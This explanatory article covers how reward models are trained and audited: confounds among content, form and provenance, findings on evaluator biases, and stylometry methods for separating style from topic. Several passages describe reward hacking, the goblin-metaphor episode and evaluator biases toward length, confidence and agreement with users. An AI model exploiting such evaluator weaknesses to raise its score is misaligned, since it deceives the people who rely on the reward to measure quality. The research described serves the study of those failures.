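# Content, Form and Provenance in Reward Models: How to Test What an Evaluator Rewards

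## What reward models are and why it matters what they respond to

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring the response. When training a language model, chatbot companies use these scores in place of human judgments, which would cost too much to collect for every answer. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human preferences they have collected, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

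The score therefore shapes much of what users read. Training pushes the language model toward whatever raises the score, whether that is accuracy or something else, such as length, a confident tone or the habits of one particular model's prose. The score alone doesn't show which of these raised it.

### From comparisons to a score

Nobody has written down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and reward models learn from such choices. The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels come from paid raters, users, or other language models. According to Lambert, a human label costs a dollar or more and a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent, so machine labels are common. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues,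 2025) used two datasets to train reward models, one of which contains 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

"Chosen" means only that a rater preferred the response to the alternative, and both may be right or both wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may also pick the more confident answer even when it is wrong.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$ and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

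$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If one response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the reward model predicts about an 82% chance that a rater will pick the first response. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The two responses in a pair always share a prompt, so the comparisons don't determine how scores on different prompts relate to each other.

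Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the rater picked the response with the score of 2.0, the penalty is 0.20. If the rater picked the other one, the penalty is 1.70, and the correction to the score difference is between four and five times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. The familiar problem with correlated predictors in logistic regression therefore applies here too.

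### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. Over many rounds, the policy's answers shift toward whatever raises the score.

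In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights don't change. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with N = 16, using answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A reward model's accuracy on their test set correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it selected. Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well, which they tried with 17 reward models. Some reward models that did very well on the test set failed to improve a policy built from a different base model.

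The third use is evaluation, which means deciding which of two language models answers better, or which answers are good enough to keep as training data. Developers often use a judge for this, a general language model prompted to score or compare responses. A reward model takes no instructions. Its standards are stored in its weights, so changing them requires more training. A judge's standards come partly from its general training and partly from its prompt, which is easy to rewrite, and a judge can also explain its verdict. Generative reward models fall between the two. They write a critique before giving a score, but developers train them specifically for judging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper presenting a set of human preference data, trained such models with reinforcement learning.

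A judge may not follow the instructions in its prompt. The prompt from MT-Bench, an early chatbot evaluation that Lambert reprints, tells the judge to ignore the responses' length and order and the assistants' names. It also tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail, which longer answers tend to have more of. One has to measure whether a judge can follow both instructions. Reward models trained on a judge's labels also need to be tested, since they can inherit its tendencies. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than machine labels.

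In what follows, "evaluator" covers both reward models and judges.

### Why the labels leave the question open

Take four invented preference pairs. Model A is a strong language model and Model B a weak one.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot (correct), 60 words, Model A | Jane Austen (wrong), 12 words, Model B |
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 (correct), 45 words, Model A | 112 (wrong), 8 words, Model B |
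| Which planet is the largest? | Jupiter (correct), 80 words, Model A | Saturn (wrong), 15 words, Model B |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (correct), 70 words, Model A | Sydney (wrong), 10 words, Model B |

A very simple scorer could give one point to any correct answer, to any answer over 30 words, or to any answer that reads like Model A's writing. All three of these scorers give the chosen response one point and the rejected response none on every row. Each therefore assigns the observed label a probability of $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, and incurs a penalty of 0.31 per pair. Because the penalties are equal, the training objective does not favor any of them, and adding four million more pairs of the same kind would not change that.

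A fifth pair does help tell the three scorers apart. The prompt is "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" Model B answers "mercury" and Model A answers "lead", each in 50 words. The accuracy scorer gives Model B's answer a 73% chance of winning, the length scorer gives it 50%, and the source scorer gives it 27%.

The fifth pair still can't distinguish every scorer, because a scorer can reward a mix of properties. One that gives a third of a point for each property fits the original four pairs exactly as well as the others do, and on the fifth pair it returns 50%, just like the length scorer. Telling those two apart requires another comparison, such as two correct answers from Model A, one of 60 words and one of 15. The length scorer gives the longer answer 73%, and the mixed scorer gives it 58%.

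Statisticians call this problem confounding. A confound varies with the property being studied and can produce the effect that property appears to have. In the table, length and source are both confounds for accuracy. More careful raters would not help, because all the labels are already correct. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that reward models can learn the wrong thing even from correctly labelled data.

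Real preference data are messier than the table, and some pairs break the pattern. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) give a reason to doubt that these exceptions teach a reward model to look past length and source. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets. One of these, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs and answers from 21 language models. Training on subsets let them compare how well the model ranked a pair when it had trained on that pair and when the pair had been held out.

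On PRISM, the reward models consistently scored some source models' answers higher than others', roughly in line with the human raters' own preferences. When a rater had instead chosen an answer from a less favoured model, the reward models predicted that choice moderately well if the pair was in their training data and much worse if it was not. The results for length were similar. The researchers think the reward models memorised the exceptions and used source and length as shortcuts for new pairs. They present these results as associations, not proof of cause. This is fair because stronger models give better answers on average, so a reward model that scored only quality would also favour them to some degree.

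### When the reward and the goal come apart

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward scores highly and what its designers want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes it as $\Delta = \hat{R} - R^*$, where $\hat{R}$ is the reward used in training and $R^*$ is the true reward, which nobody can observe directly. The length scorer is misspecified if its designers wanted correct answers, but not if they wanted long ones.

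Optimising a reward model can lead to reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and getting poor results on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that this condition is extremely strict. If there are no limits on how the policy may behave, a stand-in is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is constant. A reward model that agrees with its designers most of the time falls well short of this condition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a stand-in as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of some starting policy, and optimising the stand-in can break that correlation.

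Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their answers, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* attributes this to a reward signal for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, and the habit spread from there to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training before the company found the cause.

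A general preference for longer or more confident answers is harder to notice than goblins, because such answers often are better. Newer reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top scorer on Malik and colleagues' test set, and found biases involving length and overconfidence, as well as sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models.

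An evaluator may reward what a response says (its content), how the response is written (its form), or who or what wrote it (its provenance). High accuracy on a test set is not enough to show which of these it rewards, since all three invented scorers would get a perfect mark on any test made of pairs like the first four.

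## What counts as content, form and provenance

The content of a response includes whether it is correct and whether it answers the prompt. Form covers length, formatting, wording, tone and expressed confidence. A reader may learn a response's provenance from a label or guess it from the writing.

Content, form and provenance are sometimes easy to tell apart. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* (1947) tells the same short story ninety-nine times, including once as a sonnet, once as a dream and once in an abusive tone. In the story, a bus passenger argues with another passenger and later gets fashion advice from a friend. Haverals and Martin used thirty of these versions in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2025), an experiment on authorship labels, because the events stay recognisable while the style changes.

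Chatbot answers are harder to sort. A useful check is whether a careful reader would come away from two versions with the same information.

When a recipe written as a paragraph is turned into a numbered list, the numbering is form if the paragraph already gave the order of the steps, even though it makes the recipe easier to follow. If the paragraph didn't specify the order, the numbering adds a claim about it, which is content and may be wrong.

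A hedge is content when it reports real uncertainty. "This mushroom is edible" and "this mushroom is probably edible" make different claims, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to eat it. Researchers usually count expressed confidence as form because they can change it with a word or two without changing the stated fact. That classification fits a chatbot that opens every answer with "I think", since the phrase appears whether or not the model is sure and so gives the reader no information.

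Length is part of form, but extra words often add facts, and only padding makes an answer longer without changing the content. One answer about *Middlemarch* might name George Eliot as the author, and a longer one might add that the novel appeared in 1871 and 1872. An evaluator that prefers the longer answer may be rewarding the dates rather than the length.

The choice of a technical term can affect form alone or content as well. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" name the same event, so choosing between them is a matter of form. Replacing "robbery" with "theft" changes the claim, because only robbery requires force or the threat of it.

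A warm tone is also form, even when the prompt asks for it. If a user asks for a warm letter of condolence, a cold letter fails on content because it doesn't do what the prompt asked, so in this case the tone affects quality.

### Three meanings of "wrongly rewards form"

Machine-learning researchers call a feature "spurious" when they think a model should not rely on it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a direct causal link. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed how researchers use the word and found that very few papers relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would fail on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it was harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had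 learned to look for a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. All four objections apply to the token, but they don't all apply to a preference for bullet points, which many human readers share.

Someone who says that an evaluator wrongly rewards form may mean that a formal feature should not count for a given prompt (a normative claim) or that changing only that feature changes the score (a causal claim). Researchers test the causal claim by editing responses and measuring the average change in score, called the average treatment effect.

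The observational sense concerns true quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define it for a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and confidence, on an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used for testing. Write $R$ for the true reward and $x$ for the prompt. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}].$$

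In words, $\phi_i$ adds no information about average quality once the prompt and all the other features are known. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature structurally relevant if it does not meet this condition.

Suppose the quality of an answer equals the number of correct facts in it, and answers with three correct facts tend to be longer than answers with one. If the list of features includes the number of correct facts, length is spurious, because long and short answers with three correct facts are equally good. If the list leaves it out, length becomes structurally relevant, because longer answers are better on average. The answers are the same in both cases, so whether a feature is spurious depends partly on what else the researcher measured.

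The definition also requires that features can vary separately. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of length, which limits the number of exclamation marks in a very short answer. If the other features completely determined a feature's value, that feature could never add information and would automatically count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues also accept that preference data cannot fully identify which features are spurious.

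A feature can causally affect an evaluator's score without any normative fault in the evaluator. Suppose a user asks for installation instructions as a numbered list. A researcher rewrites a good list as a paragraph with the same steps in the same order, and the score drops from 2.0 to 0.5. Removing the numbering caused the drop, and the score should drop because the user asked for a list. On prompts like this one, numbering isn't spurious in the observational sense either.

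Observational and causal tests can also give different results for the same feature. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a toy model of reviews in which each sentence is labelled positive or negative. If 40% of the sentences praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label 80% of the time. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence would not change its label.

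The reverse can happen with negation. Suppose half the positive sentences read "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones read "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences, so neither word predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses the label. Hedging in chatbot answers could behave the same way. If hedges improve answers to uncertain questions and spoil answers to easy ones, the overall correlation between hedging and quality could be zero, but an evaluator that ignored hedging would still overrate some answers and underrate others.

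Eisenstein concludes that no statistical criterion can identify harmful correlations without knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that, unlike "pizza", many features that researchers call spurious do affect the correct label, so a good model should not ignore them. Causal tests also need a normative judgment, because an experiment can show that numbering changes the score but not whether it should. In an invariance test, a researcher changes a property and checks whether the model's output stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this property as one the analyst "believes should be causally irrelevant".

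### Can form be separated from content?

The case for ignoring form rests on the premises that writers can express the same content in many ways and that quality depends only on content. Together, these premises imply that two responses with the same content deserve the same score, however different they look. Anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of the premises.

Queneau's book supports the idea that the same content can take many forms, at least for a simple story. Changing the form of ordinary text without changing its content is much harder. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, call separating style from content a "possibly insurmountable problem". They hid nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs from a model learning to recognise authors, and still thought that some content probably reached the model.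 They know of no way to remove all of a document's content while keeping its style.

A second difficulty is that style traits tend to change together. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected twelve traits that developers often request from chatbots, such as concise, expert, friendly and polite. They had three language models answer conversational messages with one trait at a time, and also with no style instruction. The small model Qwen3-8B then judged each styled answer against a neutral one on all twelve traits, giving 144 win rates. A win rate of 50% means the instruction made no difference to that trait.

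Asking for concise answers produced a win rate of 25.6% on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for efficiency made answers seem less expert, even though asking for expertise made them seem more efficient (66.0%).

Cho and colleagues then asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert. Its win rate on expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%. Adding a signal for expertise to the model's activations cut the conciseness win rate further, to 37%. Other pairs of traits worked well together. For example, asking Qwen3-8B to be efficient as well as polite raised its win rate on politeness from 70% to 98%.

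These results show that a style instruction is a poor way to change one trait at a time. They are weaker evidence that the traits are inseparable, since a careful editor might separate them better than a prompt does. The study didn't require the concise answers to keep all the facts in the neutral ones, so some may have seemed less expert because they contained less information. The judge may also have scored longer answers as more expert because of their length. The exchanges were short and synthetic, and no human raters were used.

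What a response says can also affect its form. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalising length in such data may therefore also reward agreement with the user.

These objections don't refute the first premise, which requires only that some pairs of responses have the same content but different form, such as an answer with and without bold type. But the objections do show that researchers have to check each pair for changes in content, particularly when a language model did the rewriting.

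The second premise, that quality depends only on content, is harder to defend. A numbered list can make the same instructions easier to follow, and most people would count that as an improvement. Users also ask for particular styles. If meeting such a request counts as part of content, as with the letter of condolence, an evaluator has to look at the form to judge the content.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether evaluators can do this. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each trait had five levels, with formality running from casual to highly formal, and the four responses had to be far apart overall. A language model then wrote four new prompts, one for each response, designed to make that response the best answer. For example, a request for a legal definition of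 armed robbery calls for a short formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers calls for a long casual one. Two paraphrases of each prompt tested whether wording affected the ranking.

A reward model that ranks responses by a fixed style preference does no better on this test than guessing would on average. The four responses form six pairs, and each pair comes up twice with opposite correct answers. A model that always ranks the responses in the same order therefore gets exactly half of these comparisons right and picks the best response for one prompt in four.

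| Evaluator | Correct in pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.01% | 25.15% |
| Fixed ranking or guessing | 50% | 25% |

The first two rows show the best of the 24 evaluators that Zhou and Li tested, and even these missed the best response about half the time. The Skywork reward model gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B, a large general model used as a judge.

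RMGAP does not isolate style completely. Programs checked the maths and code answers, where Skywork's accuracy in pairs was 65.85%, but elsewhere the checks relied on language models and a manual inspection of 20% of the items. The tersest responses averaged 528 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the most verbose 1,117, and the longer ones probably contained more information. In the armed robbery example, the casual answer explains that a toy gun can count as a weapon, while the formal answer mentions only "a firearm or other deadly weapon", so the two differ in content as well as style. The prompts and responses are also synthetic, so accuracy on real users' requests could differ.

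Even with these flaws, RMGAP gives a good reason to weaken the second premise. Quality depends on content, and also on form when the form serves the prompt or the reader's needs. An evaluator should ignore differences in form that serve neither. This standard is harder to test than a rule against ever rewarding form, because someone has to decide which differences serve a purpose for each kind of prompt.

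### Three ways provenance can affect a score

An evaluator can learn from a label who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin paired thirty of Queneau's passages, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage in a pair better matched a named style. Some evaluators saw the true labels and others saw them swapped. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when its label was correct and 61.5% when the label credited Queneau, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. The language models chose it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time, a difference of 34.3 points.

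Only the labels changed, so they caused the difference. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame could have contributed, but Haverals and Martin found a similar bias in the language models when the labels read just "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". This bias is a fault in the normative sense, since a label doesn't affect whether a passage is a good imitation of Cockney.

Even when a response has no label, its writing may reveal its source. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered the responses in several ways and trained new classifiers on the altered text.

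| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Much of this fingerprint is form, since formatting alone identified the source in nearly three-quarters of cases. But Sun and colleagues could still identify many sources from summaries, which suggests that the chatbots' responses also differ in content. A researcher can swap a label without changing the text, but removing a fingerprint requires changing the form, the content or both.

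A trained classifier's success does not show that reward models use the same features. A reward model that favours one chatbot's answers may only be rewarding headings, which that chatbot uses often. In that case, it would also favour a human writer who used headings as often.

Provenance can also predict the score simply because some models are better than others. Suppose Model A answers 80% of questions correctly and Model B 60%, and their mistakes are independent. An evaluator that scores only correctness will score Model A's answer higher on 32% of questions and Model B's higher on 12%, with ties on the rest, even if it cannot tell the two models apart. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered correctly removes this advantage. If the evaluator still scores Model A higher on those questions, correctness cannot be the reason, though Model A's explanations might be better.

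## How stylometry separates an author's style from the topic

Stylometry is the quantitative study of writing style, and its oldest task is working out who wrote a text. In 1963 Mosteller and Wallace used the frequencies of common words to determine who wrote the *Federalist* papers, a set of American political essays. Today a program may perform attribution, which means choosing the author from a list of candidates, or verification, which means deciding whether two texts have the same author.

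A persistent problem in stylometry is that authors differ in topic as well as style. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of research up to September 2026, gives the example of a website user who reviews only action films. A program can identify this user by the vocabulary of action films and appear to have learned the user's style, but that vocabulary won't help it identify the same user's review of a romance.

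Topic is a confound in stylometry, as length was in the invented preference pairs. Stylometry researchers try to separate style from topic, whereas someone auditing a reward model usually wants to separate the effect of content from that of style.

### What the programs measure

The classic measurements are the frequencies of function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which appear often in nearly every text and have little to do with its topic. Baayen and colleagues (2002), whose experiment Wang summarises, had eight Dutch literature students write nine texts each on set topics. Using 60 function words, a program could identify which of two students had written a text 81.5% of the time.

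Character n-grams are strings of n consecutive characters. The phrase "the cat" contains the trigrams (n = 3) "the" and "cat", plus three that include the space. Character n-grams capture word endings, punctuation and British or American spelling, but also the stems of topical words, such as "bio".

A learned author embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training adjusts the network so that texts by the same author get similar numbers and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. The network can then compare texts by authors who were not in its training data. Training doesn't specify which properties of the text to use, so the network will use topic if topic separates the authors.

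Even function words, which seem independent of topic, can vary with it. Wang reports a study by Mikros and Argiri (2007) of Greek newspaper articles by two authors who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with the topic. Which author wrote longer sentences also depended on the topic.

Mikros and Argiri then kept only the 22 measures that looked topic-neutral. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, no better than guessing, while its accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%. For these two writers, most of the information about the author did not depend on the topic.

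### Giving every author every topic

The most direct way to control for topic is a crossed corpus, in which every author writes on every topic, so a text's topic gives no clue to who wrote it. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009) built one with 21 American undergraduates, who each wrote on six topics in six genres, including essays and chat. According to Wang, a program trained on five topics and tested on the sixth identified the right student 94% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. When the program was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, its accuracy was 82%.

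The lower figure for genres shows that controlling topic is not enough, because the same person writes differently in a chat and in an essay. The evidence is also limited. The students wrote to assigned prompts, and Wang points out that three of the most cited studies of topic use this corpus, so they are not independent replications.

### Swapping topics between training and testing

A crossed corpus prevents the program from using topic, whereas swapping the authors' topics between training and testing shows how much the program relies on topic when it can. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) uses such a swap with fan fiction, stories that fans write about the characters of an existing work, and treats each source work, or fandom, as a topic. Suppose that in training Author A writes only Harry Potter stories and Author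 B only Star Wars stories. One test keeps this pairing and another reverses it. A program that had learned only style would do equally well on both tests, while one that had learned only topic would fall from 100% accuracy on the first to 0% on the second.

The table shows average accuracy over at least ten pairs of authors. The first column comes from a separate experiment in which both authors wrote in both fandoms. Support vector machines (SVM) and naive Bayes are standard classifiers.

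| Method | Both authors in both fandoms | One fandom each, same pairing | One fandom each, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, character trigrams | 95.3% | 100% | 44.6% |
| SVM, character trigrams | 96.8% | 98.9% | 67.4% |
| SVM, rarer words replaced by asterisks | 96.7% | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| SVM, outer letters of masked words kept | 96.4% | 98.6% | 67.3% |

Naive Bayes had the best score on the ordinary test and the worst on the swapped one. Its trigrams contained plenty of information about style, since the same method reached 95.3% when both authors wrote in both fandoms. It learned topic because topic was enough to tell the authors apart in the training data. Masking helped the SVM a great deal, but keeping just the outer letters of the masked words undid the benefit.

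In an easier version, each author's training data included ten passages in the other's fandom, alongside 600 in their own. The SVM's accuracy on the swapped test rose to 83.9%, but naive Bayes reached only 51.5%. A few such passages can therefore help one learning method much more than another, although part of the SVM's gain may come from the additional training text in this version.

A low score on a swapped test may mean that topic misled the program, or just that its measurements were poor. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, found a way to tell these apart. They divided twelve *Guardian* writers into two groups of six. In training, the first group's articles were all on one topic and the second group's all on another, and for testing the groups swapped topics. If topic misleads the program, it should attribute a test article to someone in the other group,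 whose training articles were on that topic. If the program just can't distinguish two styles well, its mistakes should fall in both groups.

For any article, five of the wrong authors are in the same group as the true author and six are in the other group. If mistakes had nothing to do with topic, 6/11 of them, or about 55%, would name an author in the other group. That figure is the baseline for the last column below, which is calculated from the published error rates.

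| Method | Correct | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group | Share of mistakes in other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 style measures | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% |
| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% |
| A BERT model for each author | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% | 83% |
| Masked word n-grams, style measures and parts of speech | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 60% |
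| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 55% |

The style measures and the word n-grams (sequences of whole words) were right about equally often but made different mistakes. The style measures missed some differences between authors, and their mistakes were spread almost as if topic did not matter. The word n-grams distinguished authors within a group better but often put a text in the wrong group because of its topic.

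An ordinary cross-topic test, which uses new topics without swapping them, can hide such a difference. Part-of-speech n-grams (sequences such as "noun, verb, preposition") and models based on BERT, an early language model, both scored about 71% on that test. On the swapped test, the BERT-based models' mistakes were in the other group more than twice as often as the n-grams' mistakes.

### Holding the topic or the content fixed

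People in an online thread are usually discussing the same thing, so threads offer an easy way to match topics. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) used this to test author embeddings on posts from Reddit, a discussion site. The paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that the embeddings give a random same-author pair of posts a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

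An embedding trained without controlling for topic had an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data. When each of those pairs came from a single conversation, its AUC fell to 0.58. The underlying language model scored 0.53 on the same test before authorship training, so most of the embedding's gain from training disappeared.

Wegmann and colleagues also trained an embedding on different-author pairs from the same conversation. Its AUC was 0.71 on the unrestricted test and 0.69 on the conversation test. It lost some accuracy on the easy, unrestricted pairs, but its score was only slightly lower on the hard pairs from the same conversation. Training on different-author pairs from the same subreddit, one of Reddit's themed forums, worked nearly as well, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68 on the two tests.

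In the conversation test, all the different-author pairs shared a conversation, but only 27% of the same-author pairs did, so a shared topic became evidence of different authors. This reversal, and not just the loss of topic as a clue, may explain some of the fall to 0.58. Content can still help within a conversation, since a post that mentions "my husband" and one that mentions "my wife" probably have different authors.

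Wegmann and colleagues used a harder test to check whether the embeddings favoured style over content. For example, an embedding had to match an informal sentence with either an informal sentence about something else or a formal paraphrase of the original. The original language model matched by style 5% of the time, the embedding with no topic control 24%, and the one trained on conversations 42%. Even the best embedding therefore matched by content more often than by style, though the test is difficult because sentences with the same content share many words. A high score would not show that an embedding captures style either, because always matching sentences with different content would also produce one.

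Liu and colleagues (2026), whose results appear in Wang's survey, used parallel translations of the Bible to match content exactly and control how closely it was tied to the label a classifier had to predict. A classifier trained on data where content perfectly predicted the label scored 94.9% on test data where it still did and 55.3% where it no longer did, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on data where content didn't help predict the label scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. The first classifier would have looked better if only the first test had been used.

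Most texts have no parallel version, but a language model can write one. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, begin by having a language model paraphrase each text in a neutral style. They then give a model the neutral version of a disputed text, together with one example of a known author's text and its own neutral version. Finally, they measure how probable the model finds the disputed text's original wording. In symbols, with $N(t)$ as the neutral version of text $t$, the score is

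$$\log P\big(t_2 \mid N(t_2);\; t_1, N(t_1)\big).$$

The neutral version $N(t_2)$ supplies the content, so the example $t_1$ should help mainly by supplying the style. On one fan fiction test, this method chose the right author 70.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the best of the embeddings tested. The method counts any fact the paraphrase omits as style, so the separation depends on the quality of the paraphrase.

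### Masking content, and using nothing else

Content masking hides the words most likely to reveal the topic. In "The dogs and cats are running in the garden", a mask might hide "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden". Masking reduced the damage in the swapping experiments, but evidence from other studies is mixed.

Wang's survey reports that replacing rarer words with a placeholder raised the accuracy of simple counting methods across topics on *Guardian* articles from 66.2% to 75.1%. The effect depends on which words are hidden. In another study of *Guardian* articles, hiding only names raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.3%, while hiding all common nouns lowered it slightly, to 69.1%.

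Learned embeddings have often done worse with masking. In one comparison, hiding words by part of speech reduced the share of correct texts found in the top eight search results from 22.6% to 19.1%, though a mask learned from data raised it to 24.7%. Wang notes that no study has varied the type of model and the type of mask together, so the reason for the difference is unknown. One possible reason is that masks hide personal habits as well as topics. For example, if a writer always says "terrific" where others say "great", a mask that hides adjectives removes that evidence of who wrote the text.

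The masking study by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who wrote the survey) gives a more favourable picture of embeddings. Their heaviest mask hid nearly half of the words in the training texts. When tested on unmasked texts, the resulting embeddings ranked authors only slightly worse than embeddings trained on full text, and in some cases better. Hiding only nouns made very little difference. An embedding can therefore learn to identify authors with much less content, but one trained on full text may still use the content it has.

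A content-only baseline reverses the mask. It hides the grammatical words and tries to identify the author from the words left, "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden". Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, ran one on fan fiction from PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics. The test was supposed to be cross-topic, since none of its fandoms appeared in the training data. The content-only baseline still had an AUC of 0.961, close to the 0.966 of character n-grams.

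This result is a reason to examine the benchmark more closely, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark measures only topic. Content words also reflect a writer's preferences, as the "terrific" example shows.

### Auditing the benchmark for leaks

A cross-topic test is supposed to use topics that are absent from the training set, and a leakage audit checks whether it does. Sawatphol and colleagues compared the fandoms in the training and test sets by averaging a general-purpose embedding of meaning over each fandom's stories. In one split, the training set included *X-Men: Evolution* and the test set included *X-Men: The Movie*. The two had a similarity of 0.971 out of a possible 1. In another split, *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* were divided between the training and test sets.

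They then built a cleaner dataset, starting with the fandom least similar to the others and adding one at a time. At each step they scored every remaining fandom by multiplying its average similarity to those already chosen by its highest similarity to any one of them, then added the fandom with the lowest score. Multiplying the two keeps out a fandom that closely resembles one already chosen, even if its average similarity is low. With 70 fandoms, the highest similarity between training and test topics was 0.872.

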